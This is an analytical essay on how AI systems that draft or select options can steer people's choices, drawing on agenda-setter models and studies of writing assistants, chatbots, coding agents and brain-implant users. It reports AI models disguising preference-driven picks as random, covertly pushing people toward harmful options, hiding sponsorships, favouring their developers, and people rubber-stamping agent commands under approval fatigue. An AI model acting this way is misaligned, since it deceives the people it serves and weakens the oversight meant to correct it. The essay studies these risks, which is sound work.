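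She would be safer if she could return to an item she had refused, because she could then look at all five and take the best. In the model, she can't do this or ask for the whole list at the start. If every restaurant were listed separately, she would see all the values and choose the one worth 10.

The assumption is most plausible for someone new to a subject. A visitor who knows only that a city's fish restaurants are generally good has little to judge by except the average, but a resident with a favourite steakhouse will choose meat.

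## People who choose among options an AI has drafted

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) has left Bradford Smith unable to speak. He is the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and he uses it to move a computer cursor with his thoughts. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X and used Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies, to draft his answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

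Sometimes the AI also supplied the idea. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann describes a friend asking Smith for ideas for his girlfriend, who loves horses. An AI gave Smith a choice of replies in his own style, and he picked the one that suggested "a bouquet of carrots", which he thought was creative and funny.

Smith could refuse any draft, but then he had to type the whole reply with the implant. The neurologist Eran Klein described the choice as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Tangermann also asks whether Musk, who controls the implant, the chatbot and the platform, could influence Smith's answers, but gives no evidence that he has. We can't tell from this case how much the AI influenced Smith's replies, because we don't know what he would have written without it or which drafts he turned down.

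### Speaking in time

Many people with speech disabilities use devices that turn typed text into speech. They typically produce 12 to 18 words per minute, compared with 125 to 185 for other speakers, so the conversation has often moved on before they can finish a joke.

*Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to help people who use communication devices joke faster. The lead author, Tobias Weinberg, uses one himself. His team interviewed seven other users, then built four tools in which an AI follows the conversation and drafts jokes. Five of the seven tried the tools in role-played conversations with a researcher.

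| Tool | What the user does first | What the AI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Context bubbles | Picks remarks from a transcript, then keywords | Several jokes, which the user can edit |
| Keywords | Picks from six keywords | One joke, which the user can edit |
| Wizard | Picks keywords, then associations with them | Three jokes, which the user can't edit |
| Full-auto | Nothing | One joke, which the user can edit |

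Of the four people who tried the full-auto tool, two found it helpful and two were neutral. One of them was asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza and let the AI answer with a joke in favour of it. When the researchers asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, she replied, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

Weinberg and colleagues concluded that people will give up some control to speak in time. In earlier studies without time pressure, users of these devices had been reluctant to let an AI decide for them. But one participant asked the full-auto tool for a new joke at least 24 times, used only three of its suggestions, edited all three, and otherwise typed their own jokes. The context-bubble tool, which let people choose what to joke about, also best matched what they wanted to say. The keyword tool made people pick from words the AI had chosen, which frustrated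 some of them. One said she would have felt more in control if she could have typed the keywords herself.

Every conversation in the study was hurried, so the study can't show that haste caused people to accept the AI's jokes. The tools also differed in several ways, including the number of jokes, the number of steps and whether people could edit. With only five participants, the study can't separate the effect of the menu from the effects of the other differences.

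### Judging ideas instead of recalling them

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. One version's suggestions favoured social media and another's criticized it. The slant of the suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards, often without their noticing. Later experiments found similar effects on other social issues.

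In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how this happens. They analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They also had 19 new people write with the same kind of assistant, then played back each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking.

The suggestions appeared at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Many writers had only begun to think about what to say, and they stopped to read the suggestion and decide whether they agreed. One writer had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted the assistant's points about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

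A suggestion could influence even a writer who refused it. One writer disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and argued against the points it raised, so the assistant still affected what the text was about.

The logs fit these accounts. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. If suggestions had appeared when people writing alone paused, the suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues infer that people with an assistant spent at least 37 seconds judging suggestions.

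The researchers also sorted the suggestions and the finished texts into 20 topics. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their text were 3.97 times as high. If 20% of people would write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion about it, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that to about 50%. If we count only text people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

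Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is not strictly causal. The assistant responded to what was already on the page, so someone who had begun writing about loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because the writers didn't choose their assistant. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

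Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the topics offered from the effect of persuasion. The critical assistant brought up addiction and also argued that social media does harm, and either could have led people to write about addiction. The suggestions also interrupted people and put finished sentences where their own would have gone. A neutral list of topics would have shown how much the choice of topics matters by itself, but no group received one.

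The writers felt in control because they could reject or change anything, as legislators can under an open rule. But the committee models assume that members know which amendment they want, and these writers often didn't yet know what they wanted when a suggestion appeared. Bhat and colleagues write that the writers "could not choose which AI ideas they saw".

### Drafts that people object to and keep

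Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people work out their own opinions before an AI drafted anything. The research included 2,939 writers in the UK, 1,501 of them in the main study. For each of three political proposals, these 1,501 writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI then drafted its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this draft until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between the two versions.

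Writers edited the AI's draft only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases, preferred their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. In about half the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The table compares some of the changes the raters perceived with how acceptable the writers said such changes would be. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

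| How the AI changed readers' impressions | Size of the change | How acceptable to writers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seemed more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Writing seemed clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Writing seemed more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Political opinion seemed more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

So most writers didn't want to seem more extreme, but they approved drafts that made them seem so. The changes were smaller when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

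One possible explanation is that the writers didn't know about the problem. To test this, the researchers took a new group of 669 writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the drafts or preferred them to their own text.

In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to fix the drafts instead. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't work. They then had the AI produce several drafts and used a program to choose the one it predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the increase in perceived extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI's version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%, probably because the selected drafts also made them seem less clear and less confident.

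The third study comes closest to an experiment that varies which options people see. The writers never saw the drafts that the program rejected, and a different selection rule would have made the writers seem more or less extreme. But having the AI write several drafts at once may also have changed the drafts, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference.

Haste probably doesn't explain these results. The writers had already finished a paragraph of their own and could have chosen it with no extra work, while editing the AI's draft would have taken some effort. They had also stated their position before they saw the draft, so the AI didn't have to persuade them of anything. The draft's wording could still explain the results, but the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the menu because each writer saw only one draft on each proposal. Writers might also read more carefully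 when posting political opinions under their own names than when writing paragraphs for researchers.

### What decides which options appear

A person choosing among drafts usually can't see how the AI selected them. Researchers can find out more by giving a model a known set of options and recording what it picks.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 by how much they preferred each one. In separate conversations, they told the model that a group of friends in Los Angeles was split between two of the activities and wanted it to break the tie by picking one completely at random.

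For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Random picks would have had no relation to the scores, but the models mostly presented their picks as random.

Giving the model a source of randomness helped, but some sources helped more than others. GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14 with a coin-flip tool, but was still 0.53 with a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second. The model often read the clock before deciding which activity an even last digit would select. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did the same. It had scored climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. When the number was even, it used the rule that even meant the climb, but when that rule would have sent the friends to the nightclub, it used a different one. A committee chair could do something similar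 by waiting to see how members would vote before announcing the order of the votes.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not show this bias when they reasoned at their maximum setting. The bias may partly reflect concern for users, since the activities the models scored low were often risky or expensive. Betley and colleagues found that the models' preferences usually explained the picks better than their judgments of what was good for the user, but the two sets of scores were too similar to rule out such concern.

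The experiment separates selection from persuasion, because the friends had asked for a decision and the model didn't have to argue for either plan. But the friends supplied both options, and no real people took part. The experiment therefore shows that a model's preferences can affect its selections, but not what happens when someone chooses among options the model has drafted.

Another of their tests is closer to drawing up a shortlist. Coding agents had to score a file of answers labelled with the names of different AI models, although a single model had written them all. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and didn't tell the user that the labels had affected the scores. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load the questions and answers without the labels removed it in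 both.

### When the company has a favourite

The company that runs an assistant may also want it to promote certain options. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The simulated customers knew where and when they wanted to fly but not which flights were available.

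In the main test, a model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The other tests covered other ways a model could help a sponsor.

| What the model did | Kind of influence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Recommendation | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude Opus 4.5 28% |
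| Added a sponsored flight when the customer had asked for another airline | Menu | Grok 4.1 100%, GPT-5.1 about 90% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Framing | Grok 4.1 96%, Qwen 3 Next 66% |
| Left out prices when the comparison looked bad for the sponsor | Information | Qwen 3 Next about 25% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Information | Claude Opus 4.5 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |

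The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer. The salesperson in the veto-bargaining model treats wealthier customers in a similar way.

Wu and colleagues therefore tested changes to the menu separately from framing and missing information, but they measured only the models' behavior. No real customers took part, so the rates don't show which of these tactics would sell the most tickets. Adding a flight may do little harm, since a customer who knows what she wants can ignore it. Recommending only the expensive flight could do more harm, because the customer may never learn about a cheaper one.

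### Sorting a list and choosing from it

An AI can also narrow people's choices without favouring a sponsor. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, took pairs of pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed and had GPT-4o pick one from each pair. The model picked the more popular page more often than chance would. It did so less when it had a profile of the user, but its picks then covered a narrower range of topics.

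In the second study, researchers gave 348 people a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts and asked them to pick 10 to 15. Some people saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order set by ChatGPT, and some in an order ChatGPT based on information about them. Everyone could see all 150 items.

The order of the items made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's selections were. The only significant effect was that selections differed slightly in how unusual they were between the random and personalized orders. But when an AI with no information about the participants chose for them, it picked much more popular items than they did. An AI that had information about them picked less popular items than they did, but its selections were less varied than the first AI's.

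The sorting experiment changes the order of the options but not the options themselves, and it involves no persuasion or obvious time pressure. Its result fits the theory that order doesn't matter to a consistent person who can see every option. But the researchers compared how unusual and varied the selections were, not whether people chose the same items, so the order could have led someone to pick a different thriller without changing either measure.

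The other comparison has no human chooser. People did not choose from an AI-drafted shortlist in either study. If they had, the researchers could have separated the effect of leaving items out from the effect of letting an AI make the final choice.

### A fixed list and a dishonest adviser

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, kept the options fixed and varied the AI's advice. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated all four options, discussed the decision with an AI and then rated the options again.

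One group had a neutral adviser. A second had an AI instructed to push people covertly towards a harmful option. A third had an AI with the same kind of hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Change after talking to the AI | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Money: moved to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
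| Emotions: moved to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotions: moved to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

The paper's summary gives the first figure as 36% instead of 28%, which would still leave a large gap. In each group with a dishonest adviser, at least three-quarters of the people found the adviser helpful.

Everyone had the same four options and had rated them before the conversation, so the differences came from what the AI told people, not from the list of options. The AI sometimes made up information. Seeing the full list therefore doesn't protect someone from a persuasive adviser, although people may be more careful when real money is at stake.

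The reverse experiment would keep the AI's wording neutral and change only which options people see. One group could choose from all four options and another from a list without the best one. None of the studies discussed here did this with real people, so we can't tell from them whether an AI gains more by selecting the options or by arguing for one of them.

### How often people approve what an agent proposes

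People who use AI agents often have a narrower choice, between allowing an action and refusing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention. If nearly all the commands were safe and useful, careful users would approve nearly all of them. So Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

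The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This suggests that people stop reading after a while, which Anthropic had called "approval fatigue" in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own code.

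This experiment tests how well a veto works when people have to use it over and over. Most testers approved a command they had good reason to refuse, so the agent didn't need to persuade anyone or design a clever menu. The experiment doesn't show whether they approved it out of habit, haste or trust in the agent. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing these approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval worked badly.

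Users were much more critical of plans, which set out what the agent intends to do, and rejected 39% of them. A plan gives the user more to disagree with and comes up less often than a request to run a command. Rejecting a plan may also be an easy way to ask for changes, so the figure doesn't mean users abandoned 39% of the projects.

Many users had already given up some of their power to refuse. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests off. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Actions that pass the check now go ahead without the user's approval, and when it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed before asking the user.

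## Does an AI that drafts the options hold a setter's power?

A person who picks from an AI's drafts can refuse them all, just as the voters could refuse the highway department's bridge, but two works argue that AI can still take over much of the decision. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organization, name "AI agenda control" as one of three ways people could lose power over collective decisions. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI can leave people with what looks like a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to make one.

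In the terms of the setter model, the full argument for such a power has five premises:

1. The AI is in practice the person's only source of options.
2. The AI's aims differ from hers.
3. The AI can predict what she will accept.
4. Refusing is costly or leaves her with a poor fallback.
5. She can't see what the AI left out.

Suppose a tenant, Dana, needs to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. Letters range from 0 (apologetic) to 100 (threatening to sue), and her ideal is 70. She dislikes the effort of writing the letter herself as much as she dislikes a letter 20 points from her ideal, so she will accept any draft from 50 to 90. An AI that knows this and favours mild letters, perhaps because its developer trained it to be polite, will offer 50.

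Dana's fallback is a letter exactly as she wants it, so the AI's power comes entirely from the effort it saves her.

| Effort of writing the letter herself | Drafts she accepts | Draft she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 to 75 | 65 |
| 20 | 50 to 90 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 to 100 | 30 |
| 70 | 0 to 100 | 0 |

Dana is no better or worse off than if the AI didn't exist, because the letter moves away from her ideal by exactly as much as she saves in effort.

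### Which premises matter for which power

The AI doesn't always need all five premises.

| Kind of power | What the AI can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setter's power | Move the outcome to the edge of what the person accepts | No easy rival source, good predictions and a costly refusal |
| Gatekeeping | Keep an option away from her | No rival source, or a person who doesn't know the option exists |
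| Real authority | Win approval without scrutiny | A person who finds checking costly and expects the AI's choice to suit her well enough |

The voters in the bridge vote could have known that a $4 million bridge was possible, but only the highway department had the right to propose one. Dana can ask for a firmer letter, so an AI can keep her from getting one only if asking is too much trouble or the idea doesn't occur to her. An omission she doesn't notice can therefore give the AI some of the power that the highway department got from its legal monopoly.

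The table leaves out the premise that the AI and the user have different aims, because an AI can determine an outcome without it. If the AI shares Dana's aims, it still decides which letter she sends, but it drafts the one she wants. A difference in aims affects whether the AI uses its power at her expense.

### Other places to get a draft

Dana can ask for another draft, write her own or open a different assistant. This is a serious objection to calling the AI her only source of options.

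How much another source helps depends on what she gets from it. Suppose writing the letter herself would take 40 points of effort, and she asks the same AI for two drafts at least 20 points apart. The AI can offer 30 and 10, and she picks 30, as before. Asking for a firmer letter works better because she is making her own proposal, like an amendment under an open rule.

Changing assistants helps only if the new one has different tendencies. If it also tends to write mild letters, Dana ends up with 30 again and has wasted time switching.

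*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives some idea of how much assistants differ. Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, gave AI models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, a food company had to decide whether to halt production when contamination was within legal limits but rising. When the wording was neutral, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, always chose the option that put safety, honesty or a similar value first.

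Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. The GPT model's usual answer changed in 15 of 60 cases, and Claude's changed in only one. When the dilemma concerned the welfare of third parties, GPT's answer changed in seven of nine cases and Claude's in one. Neither model's answer changed on physical safety or honesty. A manager who switched between them would therefore sometimes get different advice, but not about whether to halt production.

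These models weren't necessarily wrong to keep recommending a halt, since many managers would want an assistant that does so. The dilemmas also came with both options already written, so the experiment measured which option the models recommended, not which options they would have proposed.

Ji points out that a well-supported person can treat an AI's career or medical advice as one input among many, but for someone with few trusted guides, the same advice may become "the dominant map of the future".

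People can weaken the AI's position by bringing a proposal of their own. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he sets out his ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. This takes some of the effort that people use AI to avoid, and it may not be enough, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study usually preferred the AI's version to one they had already written.

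### Whose aims the AI serves

An AI's aims can differ from the user's even without a sponsor. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user who mentioned possibly investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google, its developer.

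Another test by Betley and colleagues is closer to drafting a list of options. A user considering a less interesting job at another company asked for research papers on how much an interesting job matters. Again, how strongly Claude's answers endorsed having an interesting job depended on which companies the user had mentioned. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases they found as small, so a difference in aims doesn't necessarily change the outcome much.

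If the AI shares the user's aims, its control over the options helps the user. In his article for Bocconi University, Banchio calls such steering "remarkably effective" when the assistant really is looking for the user's ideal restaurant. In Dana's case, an AI that shared her aims would draft a letter at 70 and save her the effort of writing it.

An AI with somewhat different aims may even give better help. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, describe a traveller, Alice, choosing among three routes. She mistakes the second-best route for the best 10% of the time, but she always recognizes the worst. A map app that shared her ranking would show her the top two, and she would still make the same mistake. An app that ranked the worst route above the second-best would show her the best and the worst, and she would always choose the best.

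But this app also puts Alice's best route first. An app designed to steer her to the second-best route could show her only that and the third, and she would take the second-best every time. In Song and colleagues' model, the algorithm shows the items it ranks highest, whereas a setter would work out which menu would lead Alice to the item the setter prefers.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) uses simulations to argue that an AI can reduce people's future options even when it means well and suggests the action it thinks is most valuable for them. The paper proposes penalizing suggestions that have this effect. An AI that followed this rule might sometimes withhold the suggestion that would serve the user best today.

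An organization that uses a commercial model also has limited control over the model's aims. Park calls this "stacked delegation", in which a manager delegates judgement to an AI whose limits the vendor has already set. To see what a vendor's training changes, Park had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 rank five groups by priority in business decisions. The version without this training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. The trained version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time.

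A company could train an open model to its own priorities, but it would need the expertise and would have to check the result. Most individuals can only choose among the assistants that companies offer. Paying for one that earns no commissions removes a motive for steering users, but the assistant still has the values it acquired in training.

### Predicting what the person will accept

AI predictions are much less accurate than the simple setter model assumes. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI shown the 13 choices predicted 74% of their later choices correctly, and an AI shown only the instructions predicted 71%. Guessing would get about half right. An AI that misjudged Dana's limit this often would risk a refusal if it proposed an option right at that limit.

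Knowing about a person also helps an AI persuade her. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. With the same recommendation and evidence, 59.2% reconsidered when the AI fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, compared with 35.0% when it didn't.

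People noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and correctness didn't detectably change. This result concerns persuasion, but an AI could also use the same stored knowledge for agenda control.

One objection is that knowing more about someone also makes the proposals better. Suppose again that writing the letter would take Dana 40 points of effort. A typical tenant would like a letter at 50, and writing it would take him only 10 points. The table shows what Dana receives.

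| | AI knows only the typical tenant | AI knows Dana |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares the user's aims | 50, which is 20 points off | 70, exactly right |
| AI favours mild letters | 40, which is 30 points off | 30, which is 40 points off |

Letting the AI know Dana brings her letter 20 points closer to her ideal if the AI shares her aims, and moves it 10 points further away if it doesn't. She should therefore delete its memory of her only if she thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it shares her aims.

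Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, find the same trade-off in medicine. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1 and treating one who doesn't is worth −1, so a doctor with no further information treats nobody. She then asks an AI how a particular characteristic, which 40% of patients have, relates to the need for treatment.

At best, the 40% are exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but the AI claims that none of them do and that two-thirds of the others do. The doctor knows that 40% of all patients need treatment, and the false report is consistent with this because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. She therefore treats the other 60%, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

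Fudenberg and Liang show that a doctor can limit the harm a hostile AI can do by giving the AI only characteristics that single out small groups. If the AI is given only a characteristic that 1% of patients have, a hostile AI can cause unneeded treatment for at most 1% of patients. But a helpful AI can then identify at most 1% of patients as needing treatment, even if 25% do. Unlike their hostile AI, a setter doesn't have to lie, but withholding information from a setter similarly limits how much it can help.

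### What it costs to say no

People often refuse chatbots' suggestions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classified conversation turns by whether the chatbot had tried to steer the user and whether the user went along. When people used the chatbot as an assistant, they followed its steering in 34.4% of turns and rejected it in 30.1%, so they turned down nearly half of its attempts.

Refusing a suggestion for dinner may take one line and leave a person no worse off, but if she refuses a finished draft, she still has the work to do. Refusing can also get harder over time. Boudreaux warns in the RAND interview that people who depend on AI may lose the skills they would need to take back control. If Dana stops writing letters, and the effort of writing one rises from 5 points to 20, the AI can move her letter from 65 to 50, even though she has the same right to refuse as before.

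Boudreaux treats convenience as a possible warning sign. Dana's example partly supports this, since the AI can move her letter by exactly as much as it saves her in effort. But a convenient AI that shares her aims is also the best one she could have, so she can't judge from convenience alone how far the AI has moved her, only how far it could.

People can refuse an AI's options more easily when they have a usable fallback. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. To keep these, an organization has to pay people to practise work that an AI could do faster. Dana could do this by writing some of her letters herself, even when she doesn't need to.

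### Options that nobody sees

Boudreaux says, "The options the AI excludes are just not there anymore," but people can look for missing options. For example, a traveller who suspects an assistant has left out a cheap flight can check another site.

This works when Dana has some idea of what is missing. She could search for firmer letters, but if she doesn't know that her city has a housing inspector, she won't look for a way to complain to one.

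An AI can also show people which considerations they haven't explored, as the agent in *Why This and Not That?* (2026) did while people were making a decision. People chose where to take the conversation next at 232 points, and 45.3% of the time they chose the direction the agent would have picked. In 45.7% of the other 127 cases, they moved to a different neglected consideration. So people often broadened their search in directions the agent would not have picked. These rates don't show how many would have broadened their search without the agent, and whoever draws up the list of considerations also has some control over the agenda.

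Another remedy is to require varied options. If the AI has to offer letters at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, Dana picks 75, which is only 5 points off, whatever the AI prefers. The range matters more than the number of drafts, as the earlier pair at 30 and 10 showed. But five letters take longer to read than one, and someone still has to decide how the options should differ, because all five could leave out the housing inspector.

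### Groups, individuals and the RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux base their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if it can get whatever its members agree on, no matter how everyone else votes. It is minimal if losing any member would end that power. In a three-member council that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition.

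If the council gives votes to two AI systems, any three of its five members can decide, which makes ten minimal coalitions. Only one consists entirely of people, six include one AI, and three include both. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, along with the size and membership of the minimal ones. They warn of an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

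The model includes AI systems joining the deciding group, people losing their place in it, and AI control of the agenda. In the last case, the AI has no vote but shapes which alternatives people see. If an AI drafted every budget for the original council, a count of the votes would still show three pairs of people in charge.

The measures don't carry over easily to one person. Dana is the only member of the only decisive coalition both before and after the AI starts drafting her letters, so a count of votes doesn't change even if her letter moves from 70 to 30. She also fits the formal description of the end state, since a single coalition decides everything, although she is a free person deciding for herself. Boudreaux says that he and Moon were focused on collective agency, so this isn't a flaw in the model. We could extend the idea to Dana by asking whose help each outcome requires. She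 needs no help to send a letter she can write herself, but she needs the AI to send one she can't.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate is as hard to interpret as an approval rate, since Dana would accept drafts both from an AI that shares her aims and from one that can predict which drafts she would refuse. The time she has is more informative because it affects how hard it is for her to refuse a draft.

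Ji's argument covers both "persons and groups", but it is mostly about a different kind of power from a setter's. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, life-changing decisions that are hard to undo. Ji writes that the illusion of opting "can arise amid abundant options", but a setter's power would be much weaker if the chooser had plenty of good options.

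One of Ji's cases concerns a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting with an agent who didn't exist. He later took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The chatbot deceived him and encouraged his hopes, but it didn't control which options he could choose from.

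The setter model assumes the chooser already knows what she wants. Ji writes about people who are still working that out, so the argument is closer to Bachrach and Baratz's broad idea of nondecision-making. It overlaps with agenda control in what Ji calls drift, where people follow a path partly because they can't see an alternative. Ji argues for this on philosophical grounds and doesn't measure how often drift happens.

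Some of Ji's remedies would still limit a setter. Systems would have to disclose which alternatives they make less visible, and keep alternatives in view before a person commits irreversibly. Institutions would improve people's fallback by giving them a second chance when a path that an AI recommended fails.

### Three people and their assistants

The premises apply differently to a person using a chat assistant, a manager approving an AI agent's plans, and a person whose brain implant makes selecting an option much easier than composing one.

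| Premise | Chat user | Manager | Implant user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the only source | Usually weak, since she can ask elsewhere | Strong if only the agent has studied the problem | Strong in a fast conversation |
| Aims differ | Depends on the assistant and the topic | Depends largely on the vendor | Depends on the model and its training data |
| AI predicts acceptance | Limited, but better with a memory | Better with a record of past approvals | Potentially strong if it learns from every message |
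| Refusing is costly | Often weak | Rejecting a plan is easy but replacing it is not | Strong |
| Omissions are hidden | Strong on unfamiliar subjects | Strong | Weaker if he already knows what he wants to say |

Chat users are in the best position to limit an AI's control over their options. On a familiar subject, they can recognize a poor suggestion and ask for something else, so the AI has little of an agenda setter's power. On an unfamiliar subject, it can still act as a gatekeeper by leaving out options they don't know about.

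The manager's case is closer to Aghion and Tirole's model than to the setter model. Suppose the agent learns the value of every plan in 95% of decisions, while the manager has time to do so in only 5%. By their formula, she picks her own favourite 5% of the time and approves the agent's about 90% of the time. If the agent's favourite is worth 90% as much to her as her own, she can expect about 86% of the best possible result, compared with 5% without the agent.

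She has gained a lot but given up nearly all of her real authority. If the agent's favourite were worth only 60% as much as her own, she could expect 59% of the best result and would still approve its plans. Park similarly warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off.

Automated checks solve only part of this problem. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while its automated check blocked 89%. But a check for dangerous actions won't show a manager that the agent left out a cheaper plan. She would learn more by asking for two plans that differ in a way she specifies, such as one that needs new software and one that doesn't. This takes extra computing and reading time, and it's most useful before the agent has done the work, when changing course is still easy.

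### When selecting is much easier than composing

Bradford Smith, who uses his implant to choose among an AI's replies, can refuse any of them and type his own. A close connection to an AI can weaken this veto without removing it. If Dana had such an implant, writing the letter herself might take 40 points of effort instead of 5, and an AI that favours mild letters could move her letter from 65 to 30.

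She would be no worse off than with the implant alone. But an AI that shared her aims would have given her the letter she wanted with no effort, and her veto can't force the AI to offer that letter.

In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) note that for people who type slowly on communication aids, rejecting or editing a suggestion often takes disproportionate effort. Tobias Weinberg recorded what he typed on his own aid for seven months, trained a model on the text and then used its suggestions every day for three months.

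The model picked up his multicultural way of speaking, but its output sometimes included private details at the wrong moment. The output was also more polite than his own speech. He had avoided swearing and certain jokes while he knew he was recording, and then removed other expressions that he didn't want the model to produce on its own. So a menu can leave things out even when the user supplies all the training data and no company is trying to steer him. This is one person's experience, and he can use a full digital keyboard, so he loses less by refusing than Smith does.

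With some implants, the AI has influence before the user sees any options. Smith moves a cursor, but other devices try to turn the brain activity behind speech directly into words. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a device decodes high-level features such as meaning, a language model's predictions can outweigh the evidence from the brain.

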